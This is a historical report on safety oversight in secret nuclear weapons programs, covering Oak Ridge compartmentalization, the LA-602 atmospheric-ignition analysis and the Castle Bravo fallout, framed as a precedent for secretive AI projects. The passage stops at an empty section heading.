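# Safety Oversight in Secret Nuclear and Defense Programs as a Precedent for Secret AI Projects

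## How secret weapons programs work and who checks their safety

A secret weapons program is a government effort to design, build and test weapons behind legal barriers that keep out most people, including most of the experts who could judge the work. The best documented cases are the nuclear weapons programs of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. From the 1940s on, the people who ran them handled materials that could contaminate the surrounding countryside or kill everyone in a room, and they judged for themselves whether the work was safe. In open science or ordinary industry, an engineer at another firm, a rival professor or an inspector may notice a hazard that the people in charge have missed. Secrecy excludes most of these observers, which leaves open the question of who will find such hazards in a secret program.

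Artificial intelligence now raises the same question. In a secured AI project, a company or government keeps its models and research closed to outsiders for security or competitive reasons. The people who build the models therefore also hold nearly all the evidence about whether the models are dangerous. This report compares these projects with nuclear programs because nuclear programs worked this way for decades, and governments have since opened enough of the files for historians to check what the insiders caught and what they missed.

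### Classification, clearance and need to know

The U.S. Code defines classified information as information that officials have determined, under a presidential order, to need protection against unauthorized disclosure, and have designated as such. Nuclear weapons information is instead secret by default, without any such decision, unless the government has declassified it. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress carried the strict wartime controls into peacetime in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected material Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's short official definition, *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. A reference article also titled *Restricted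 Data* says that such information is usually called "born classified" and that, on the common reading, the rule applies even to information that no government agency created. A safety calculation about a plutonium plant can therefore be secret from the moment an engineer writes it down.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets. A clearance alone gives little access, because the person must also have a "need to know," meaning that their current job requires the information. Managers compartmentalize a program by applying that test to everyone, so that each worker gets only the information their own task requires.

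The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, set the pattern for later secret weapons programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* credits it with pioneering or refining compartmentalization, hidden budgets, cover stories for secret sites and minimal notice to Congress. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes regulations under which employees worked as far as possible in small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work. The Army broke up plant blueprints so that no one person could see what a plant was for, and had equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the factories for enriching uranium, were given a plausible but false explanation of the process they ran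 and what it produced. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), a chemist from that plant recalls that he had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of prison.

General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, thought compartmentalization was "the very heart of security" and that it made people more efficient by keeping them at their own work. But someone has to decide beforehand what each worker needs to know, and that person can decide well only about dangers they have already recognized.

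### What Oak Ridge had not been told

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. The best-known account of what went wrong between the two sites comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who was then a young group leader at Los Alamos.

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons escape first, which depends on how much uranium is in one place, how tightly packed it is and what surrounds it. Water makes a growing reaction more likely because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Physicists knew most of this before the Manhattan Project began. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an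 official history, describes how Enrico Fermi's group found in the 1930s that hydrogen slows neutrons and that slow neutrons work best, and how a team at Columbia University had shown by March 1940 that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes how an unrelated problem led to the discovery of a safety hazard at Oak Ridge. Staff there could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples held, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and watch them. Army officers objected that Los Alamos information had to stay at Los Alamos, but he went. At the plant, he saw men wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they planned to handle it the same way once it was purified. They said yes. They had not considered that it might explode until he asked. The senior people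 at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were making.

The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed (Feynman remembers "20 kilograms or whatever it was") and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know about the effect of water. Feynman says that in solution, less than a hundredth as much could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed, Los Alamos knew the neutron physics, and the plant's staff knew where the tanks and boxes stood, but nobody had all of this information until Segrè went to Tennessee about the assays.

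J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups calculated how much uranium could safely come together, one for solutions and one for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the numbers to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes stacked in one room but missed the boxes on the other side of the wall.

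The physical dangers were easy to address by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes apart. Deciding what to tell the staff was harder. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give them the safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood how things worked. He used a statement Oppenheimer had given him for emergencies, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge had the full explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

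Later events support Feynman's side of that argument. The staff set up small groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers designed a new plant for the separated material, meant to keep uranium from accumulating if any single valve stuck. Rules written for the old building would have been little help in designing it. When Feynman returned some months later, he could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he had found a problem they had missed.

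Feynman, a gifted storyteller and the hero of this memoir, told it decades later and gave the numbers from memory. His remark that the plant "would have blown up" probably overstates the danger, which he describes elsewhere in the same passage as a burst of deadly radiation. The setting is reliable, however. In 1943 the Los Alamos governing board had pressed for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge because it needed production schedules to plan its work, but it only got permission for Oppenheimer to visit. Knowing the physics did not end the hazard. On June 16, 1958, a solution of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant accidentally flowed out of an "always safe" container and formed a critical mass, the amount at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

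Most wartime complaints about compartmentalization concerned lost time. The physicist Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress that it had delayed the project by eighteen months, because the people who knew two related facts were in different compartments. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month because he could not accept the policy. James Franck conceded after the war that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but described a "stiff price" in wasted talent. Feynman recalled taking over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and who had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for a lecture on the purpose of the work, they finished nine in three months. Some of that speed must have come from other changes, since Feynman replaced a distracted manager and the group began running several problems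 at once.

A loss of safety is harder for a manager to notice than a late calculation. At Oak Ridge, the plant seemed to be running normally apart from its assays, and nobody could see that anything was missing.

The security that the policy provided in exchange for these drawbacks is difficult to measure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of project information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently through careless talk. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that project leaders found no German spying during the war, but that Soviet spies at Los Alamos obtained a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb, and project agents did not notice until late summer 1945.

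### The operator as its own regulator

The 1946 law transferred the American complex from the Army to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over in 1947. Congress broke up the AEC in the mid-1970s. A successor agency ran the weapons work for two years before the Department of Energy (DOE) took over in 1977. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous branch of DOE, has managed the work since 2000. The production sites listed in the U.S. Code include the Pantex Plant in Texas, Savannah River in South Carolina and, still, Y-12 at Oak Ridge.

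Safety oversight stayed much the same through all these name changes. It relied on self-regulation, meaning that the organization that ran the hazardous activity also set and enforced its safety rules. One reason was that the government owned the weapons plants, so they did not need the licenses that private reactor operators did. The other was secrecy. An outside inspector could not examine a weapons plant without access to Restricted Data, which the agency under inspection controlled. When Congress broke up the AEC, it gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but left the weapons plants largely to regulate themselves. It did not create an outside safety board for them until 1988.

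### What Congress knew during the war

Legislators might have provided an outside check, but Groves applied compartmentalization to them too. His rule was that no one should have access by virtue of office alone. This was easy to enforce in the first years because the money came from a general Army engineering budget. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, began asking about the Hanford plant near Pasco, Washington, without knowing that the project was going to make plutonium there. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone.

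By early 1944 the sums had grown too large to hide from all of Congress. Project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so in February Stimson, together with the Army's chief of staff and the government's chief science administrator, briefed three House leaders. In June, Stimson and others briefed four senators. These seven promised to get the money approved without discussion of its purpose, and the rest of Congress mostly took their word for it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorized $800 million that year without realizing what it was for.

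War Department officials talked one congressman, Albert Engel of Michigan, out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943, but in February 1945 he cited rumors of extravagance and demanded to inspect the sites. Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, recommended in a memo showing Engel a rough analysis of costs for land, housing, roads and the like, which he believed would satisfy the congressman "for the time being". In May, Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge for two days with Groves as their guide, and they left convinced that the project's money had been well spent.

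Engel's question and the tour were both about money. The House leaders had heard about the bomb's history, cost, scientific basis, likely power and place in the war. In the National Counterintelligence Center's account of these meetings, nobody brings up the safety of the plants, and a legislator probably could not have known to ask about it.

### Six kinds of oversight

People inside and around these programs did look for dangers, and the arrangements under which they looked fall into six types:

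- The internal calculation, in which a program's own scientists work out whether a disaster is possible, as they did before the first bomb test on the question of igniting the atmosphere.
- In-house monitoring, in which the operator measures its own contamination, as at Hanford.
- The accident inquiry, which starts after something has gone wrong. The main cases are the 1957 accidents at Windscale in Britain and Mayak in the Soviet Union.
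- The cleared advisory committee, made up of outside experts who hold security clearances and can recommend but not order.
- The strong internal safety authority, an office inside the program with real power over the work. The US Navy's reactor program is the model.
- The statutory outside board, which Congress sets up by law. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the product of the 1988 law, is the American example.

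Four questions apply to each type of arrangement: who sees the evidence, who can object, who must answer the objection, and who can stop the work. Oak Ridge had no formal arrangement of any of these types and improvised its answers. Segrè saw the evidence because the assays had failed and the Army bent its own rule. He could object because he knew the physics and had a laboratory director's support, while a worker pushing the tank had neither. The colonel had to answer because refusing would have left the Army solely responsible. Only the Army could have stopped the plant, and Groves later wrote of the whole project that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

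## The calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

The best-known internal safety calculation in a secret weapons program began in July 1942, before Los Alamos existed. Oppenheimer had brought a few theoretical physicists to the University of California, Berkeley, to work on the design of an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others at the gathering. They also discussed a far more powerful weapon, later called the hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting nuclei (fission). The hydrogen bomb would use the heat of that explosion to force light nuclei together (fusion), which also releases energy.

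Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nearly four fifths of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If an explosion made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the group also considered nitrogen fusing with hydrogen from water vapor. If the reaction did spread this way, a single test could kill everyone on Earth.

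Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened next. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton met his train and drove him to a lakeside vacation house in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke, citing Compton's memoir, report that the two men decided they would need experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would overcome their repulsion and react. He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he returned.

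Few people were better qualified to judge the question than Bethe, who had worked out in the late 1930s how fusion powers the stars. But he was describing a calculation he had done almost fifty years earlier. The calculation also rested on theory alone, because nobody in 1942 had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### What the scientists had in hand at the first test

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, numbered LA-001, but historians know it only from references to it. Bethe remembered Konopinski's work as much better than his own and said it had made the answer "absolutely clear" before anyone tested a bomb. He may well have been right, but the full analysis that survives dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, and nobody now knows how closely it follows the earlier one.

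The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Shortly beforehand, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension. His own worry was that the initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons, would fail; he had helped to design it. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a much shorter flash. His first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, which people near him had been joking about a few minutes before.

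In a letter to Fermi that October, Teller wrote that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first atomic test because the scientists had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to emphasize the earlier uncertainty in contrast to his new confidence. Still, his view of the earlier risk carries weight because he had both raised the question and helped to answer it.

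### How the 1946 report works

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the surviving analysis as a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. The government declassified it in 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

Like an ordinary fire, a nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore estimated both rates at a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

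They lacked some of the numbers they needed, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable." A reassuring answer then holds even if the guesses are wrong, provided that every guess errs toward danger.

**Energy production.** They judged the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei to be the most dangerous reaction, since oxygen and the other common nuclei in air are much more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways, and they assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), their figure for the one that emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). By comparison, chemical burning releases a few electron volts per molecule.

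They next needed the cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so they used the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), and assumed that every hit would cause a reaction. But nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so at lower energies most of them never touch. One version of the calculation ignored this repulsion and used 2 barns at all energies. The other used 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to overcome the repulsion, and at lower energies applied the physicist George Gamow's formula for the small probability that two nuclei will get through the barrier anyway.

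Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. In air at 10 MeV, with about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter, any two nuclei move relative to each other at an average of roughly 19,000 kilometers per second. With a cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus then reacts about once every 7 microseconds. Each reaction releases 17.7 MeV and involves two nuclei, so energy production is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond. The general formula in LA-602 for a constant cross section, 0.42√T with the temperature T in MeV, gives the same result.

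**Energy loss.** At these temperatures electrons are separated from their atoms, and they emit X-rays when they are deflected by nuclei. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry energy out of the hot region. Here too the physicists made an assumption that would make ignition seem more likely. They assumed that all the fusion energy went first to the nuclei and only then to the electrons. The electrons would therefore stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than if both were at the same temperature. To find out how much cooler, they looked for the electron temperature at which the electrons radiated energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it.

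**The safety factor.** At the low end of the range, where repulsion keeps most nuclei apart, the losses are thousands of times larger than the production. This ratio, the safety factor, falls as the air gets hotter. In the abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces, the physicists call its drop to about 1.6 the "only disquieting feature" of their result. It reaches that value slightly above 10 MeV. In the example above, the electrons would then radiate about 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV that fusion produced.

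Bethe put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees, far below the 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees) at which the margin was 1.6. A margin that small would be little protection for all life on Earth if a bomb could heat the air that much.

**The amount of air.** A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air at once. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion would carry off much of the energy, and the physicists calculated that they would travel about 57 meters before giving it up. In a smaller ball of hot air, the particles would escape into the surrounding cold air and the reaction would die out. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought at most 1 percent would, which made the requirement about a hundred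 times greater. The Trinity explosion released the energy from the fission of a little over one kilogram. The physicists did warn that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of equal energy, because it would lose less of its output as radiation inside the weapon.

Heating so large a sphere would also cause a further energy loss. X-rays on their way out would collide with hot electrons and take energy from them, which would cool the electrons and, through them, the nuclei. The effect is named after Arthur Compton, who won the Nobel Prize for discovering how X-rays scatter off electrons. LA-602 does not include this loss in its figure of 1.6. A larger burning region would produce more of these collisions, so the physicists expected them to quench the reaction within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

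They also looked for ways their argument could fail. Intense heating over an ocean might add hydrogen to the air as steam, but they estimated that hydrogen would react with nitrogen no more readily than they had already assumed nitrogen would react with itself. Particles from the first reactions might also set off others. In the measurements available to them, neutrons and alpha particles reacted with nitrogen with a cross section of at most about an eighth of a barn.

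On the last page, however, the physicists allowed that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere, with disastrous results around the world. They thought it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

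The atmosphere could have burned only if the estimates of the fusion rate, the temperature, the heated volume and the Compton loss were all badly wrong in the same direction. But the physicists were asking only whether the atmosphere would ignite. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the physicists did not consider one reaction that did take place on a large scale, in which neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere.

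### An objection from outside, and a measurement

The question had come up again in early 1946, when the Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs against ships in the Pacific, with at least one explosion under water. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the form of the argument. He wrote that "even the best human intellect" could not imagine what might happen far into new territory, and that the case for running the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He was less afraid that the world would end than that the public would later find out how flimsy the reasoning had been and turn against science altogether.

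Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves on March 13. There is no sign that it changed the Navy's plans. It may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602 five months later, but only the timing suggests this.

Two days after Bradbury passed the letter on, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article for the public in which Bethe (1946) addressed much the same worry. He argued that the relevant physics was already familiar, because particles in the heated air or water would have less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and theory had a good record at low energies. The main thing that could throw off an estimate was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily. Bethe said that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

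He also compared the bomb with the stars. The center of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, is far hotter than air or water near an atomic bomb, and stars contain plenty of the same elements. Yet their nuclei react so slowly that the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. A star stays hot because its radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small hot region in the sea would lose its heat at once. He called this astronomical evidence supplementary because knowledge of the inside of stars was partly theoretical.

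People outside the program could not read LA-602, so Bethe's article was more useful to them. A physicist without a clearance could follow most of the reasoning and take only a few facts about the bomb on trust. Bethe concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins," but wrote that a detailed new study would be "absolutely essential" before testing any improved bomb.

The measurement that LA-602 had called for came after President Truman decided in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. A small team under Alex Zucker, a young physicist who had arrived that August, did the work at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge. According to a local history from Y-12, Zucker first built a source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons. From the spring of 1951 he spent about nine months installing a 63-inch cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles, in the gap of a magnet that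 had once separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He and Harry Reynolds then fired nitrogen at nitrogen and found the cross section too small for atmospheric ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that it was smaller than the geometrical value in LA-602, so that guess had overstated the danger.

The two accounts differ on what the experimenters knew. In the Y-12 version, Zucker seems to understand from the start that he is checking whether a bomb could destroy the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke cite Zucker's recollection that, for security reasons, nobody directly told him and his colleagues what the data were for. Both could be true if he guessed the purpose or learned it later. If the physicists did not know, they could supply a number but could not judge whether it was the right one to ask for. The Oak Ridge staff whom Segrè had visited during the war were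 in the same position.

### The "three in a million" figure

Many retellings claim that the scientists calculated the chance of destroying the world as slightly less than three in a million and went ahead. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after interviewing Compton. He told her of his alarm when Oppenheimer came to see him, and said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article as saying that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance was more than "approximately three in one million," and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less."

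Horgan later gave the number as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck probably printed three in a million, since Inside Science quotes her wording directly.

No known calculation produced either number. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of the risk in LA-602, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates of energy flow, and turning it into odds would also require a judgment of how likely the inputs are to be wrong. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's estimate or Konopinski's better one, so it is unclear what calculation Compton could have had in mind.

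Bethe explained the figure in two different ways. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Kent asked him about it through an intermediary, and Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large." Kent finds the second explanation easier to believe, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that showed him gambling with the human race. That seems right, although Compton's silence is weak evidence of what he said in the interview.

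If Compton did give the figure of three in a million, it is better evidence of how much risk he would accept than of how much there was. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1942, so that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. A reasonable person might have accepted that to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first. But it seems to have been Compton's private limit, and there is no sign that anyone discussed it with him or wrote it down at the time.

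In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the oceans. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This was stronger language than he and his colleagues had used in the 1940s, but by 1975 they had the Oak Ridge measurements and three decades of tests. The Soviet Union's largest bomb, exploded in 1961, had released about 50 megatons, some 2,500 times the energy of Trinity.

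Dudley's physics was poor, and the weapons laboratories had little patience with it. Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore laboratory, declined to clear up what he called Dudley's "confusion" on several points in an official letter, *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*. But the government had asked Livermore to re-examine the risk, and Batzel reported that very conservative calculations ruled it out, even for unrealistically large bombs.

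Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a much fuller treatment in *Physical Review A* in 1979. They asked what a planet would have to be like for a nuclear explosion to spread through its air or seas. Nitrogen could not sustain such a reaction. An ocean could, if it held twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's oceans do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons in it, about 400,000 times the largest ever exploded. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. Their analysis appeared in an ordinary scientific journal, where any physicist could look for mistakes, 37 years after Teller asked his question.

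### Who checked, who knew and who could have stopped the test

The scientists got the right answer by a huge margin. Whether they had a good way of getting it is harder to say.

Some parts of the process went well. Teller could raise an alarming idea because the theorists at Berkeley talked freely and each knew the whole problem. Oppenheimer took him seriously and told his superior within weeks, even though a delay then might have made the project lose momentum. Bethe checked the idea separately, and Konopinski checked it again in more detail.

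But everyone who checked was working on the bomb. Teller and two colleagues wrote the report that answered the question he had raised. Compton heard the alarm in person but, if Bethe remembered correctly, never received the calculations that answered it. Oppenheimer, Groves, the secretary of war or the president could have held up the test, but no evidence has come to light that the scientists put the question to the civilian leaders. In Germany, Hitler did hear about a similar question, according to his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler "was plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. Speer wrote this long afterward in a memoir in which he often flatters himself, and the German physicists had other reasons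 to doubt that they could build a bomb during the war.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the most direct criticism of the American review in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He credits the team with real effort but says it worked under poor conditions for finding the truth. Secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The scientists also wanted the bomb to work for their country's sake, which could have made them too ready to believe reassuring results. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. He adds that Los Alamos later made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation, when a 1954 bomb test produced three times its predicted yield.

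Ord suggests two remedies that would not have required telling anyone outside the project. One is a red team that would make the strongest possible case against going ahead. It could have argued that the reaction was possible after all, or that even a very small remaining chance was too high. The other is a second team of physicists who would analyze the problem without seeing the original team's work, to check whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

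One objection to requiring outside review is that the project already had the best people and they were right. Bethe knew more about fusion than almost any outside reviewer would have, and a red team of less able physicists could have wasted months on objections he had quickly resolved. Every later check, including some by people with much better data, confirmed the original conclusion.

This defends the 1942 answer well but the method less well, because able physicists working in closed groups did make mistakes about the bomb. Ord gives several examples. The American program assumed for two years that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle, until the British pointed out the problem. The British wrongly wrote off graphite as a material for reactors, and the Americans corrected them. The Germans made the same mistake about graphite and never found out,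 because they had no second team to tell them. A separate check on atmospheric ignition would not have settled who had the right to accept the risk, but it would have taken only a few physicists a few weeks, in a project that was paying for several ways of enriching uranium at once.

There is also an argument that secrecy improved the report. In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it with the public safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could admit to remaining doubts because they were writing for other scientists, who would not panic or cut off their funding. Reviewers who know that the press will read their work have a reason to leave such doubts out. The two reports do differ in tone,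 but this may have had less to do with secrecy than with money, since nobody in 1946 expected a frank paragraph to end the weapons program.

The collider review also shows that a closed report misses criticism from outsiders. In Kent's account, the Brookhaven reviewers set an upper limit on the risk that in one case was as high as 1 in 5,000, and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." Kent, a physicist with no part in the project, objected after reading their paper. The reviewers then withdrew the reassuring language and relied on the theoretical arguments, which were much stronger. Brookhaven was slower to respond, and in October 2002 its website still directed readers to the original version.

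## Castle Bravo and the chance that a safety calculation is wrong

At 6:45 a.m. on March 1, 1954, an American task force exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States ran as a United Nations trust territory. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, while Los Alamos had expected about 6 megatons. It was the largest nuclear explosion the United States ever set off, and its fallout injured people more than 100 miles away whom the planners had judged safe.

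That morning, the predictions of the bomb's power and of where the fallout would land both proved wrong. The error about the fallout did more to cause the injuries, though popular accounts often attribute them to the error about the bomb's power.

### The yield

The bomb's fusion fuel contained two kinds of lithium. According to Ord, who gives the usual account of the mistake, the designers counted on lithium-6 and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but lithium-7 supplied more energy than lithium-6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, while other published figures range from four to eight.

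The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the exact reasons for the miscalculation were still classified sixty years later. In the comments under *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks the designers considered lithium-7 but were unsure how well it would burn, rather than simply overlooking it.

They had also allowed for a larger explosion than they predicted. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a government history drawn from the task force's records, describes a February 18 message from Los Alamos that gave an upper limit of 15 megatons, "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations." William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told his staff to position aircraft and people for an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think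 this precaution may have saved lives.

### The fallout forecast and the decision to fire

An explosion at ground level sucks up soil, or in this case coral, which falls back coated with radioactive material. To predict where it would land, the planners had to estimate how the debris would spread through the mushroom cloud and where the winds at each height would carry it. Their best evidence came from Mike, a 10.4-megaton test at nearby Eniwetok Atoll in November 1952, but they could account for only about 5 percent of Mike's debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that Mike's fallout blew over open sea, and the monitors seem to have looked for it only on islands.

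The planners tried to be cautious. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual 6, included smaller particles than earlier studies had found necessary, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they applied these margins to an assumed column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across inside the stratosphere and dropped coarse particles within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet's redrawn danger zone, based on a cloud of roughly that size, includes the atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik.

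They argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had performed as designed. A 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud that was 45 miles across within ten minutes and still growing.

At the midnight briefing before the Castle Bravo test, forecasters could not tell which way the light winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet would blow. They plotted the worst case, a 10-knot wind toward the east, which would carry fallout toward Rongelap and Rongerik. The officers decided that fallout would need 12 to 15 hours to get to Rongelap and so should not reach it, and the test went ahead.

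Kunkle and Ristvet dispute critics' claim that this briefing proves the commanders knowingly fired toward inhabited islands. They argue that debris at those heights would have dropped within an hour or two into the trade winds, which blew it back toward Bikini. The fallout on Rongelap came from much higher up. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, so both had institutional reasons to defend the commanders. But photographs of the cloud and measurements of the fallout from a similar test that May support their account. Kunkle and Ristvet also criticize the task force, noting that its plan called for recordings of the command's discussions but the final report contains no transcripts. One possible reason, they write, is that the recordings reflected badly on the command.

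The commanders can be criticized more fairly for leaving people on the islands. Before Mike, the task force had moved the population of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. The planners of the 1954 tests set out to avoid evacuations because their budget was smaller and Mike's fallout had seemed harmless. Moving people in advance would have protected them whether the mistake was in the yield, the cloud or the wind. Wellerstein calls the radiological disaster "utterly avoidable," even with the uncertainties about yield and weather, and he seems right on this point.

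### The people under the cloud

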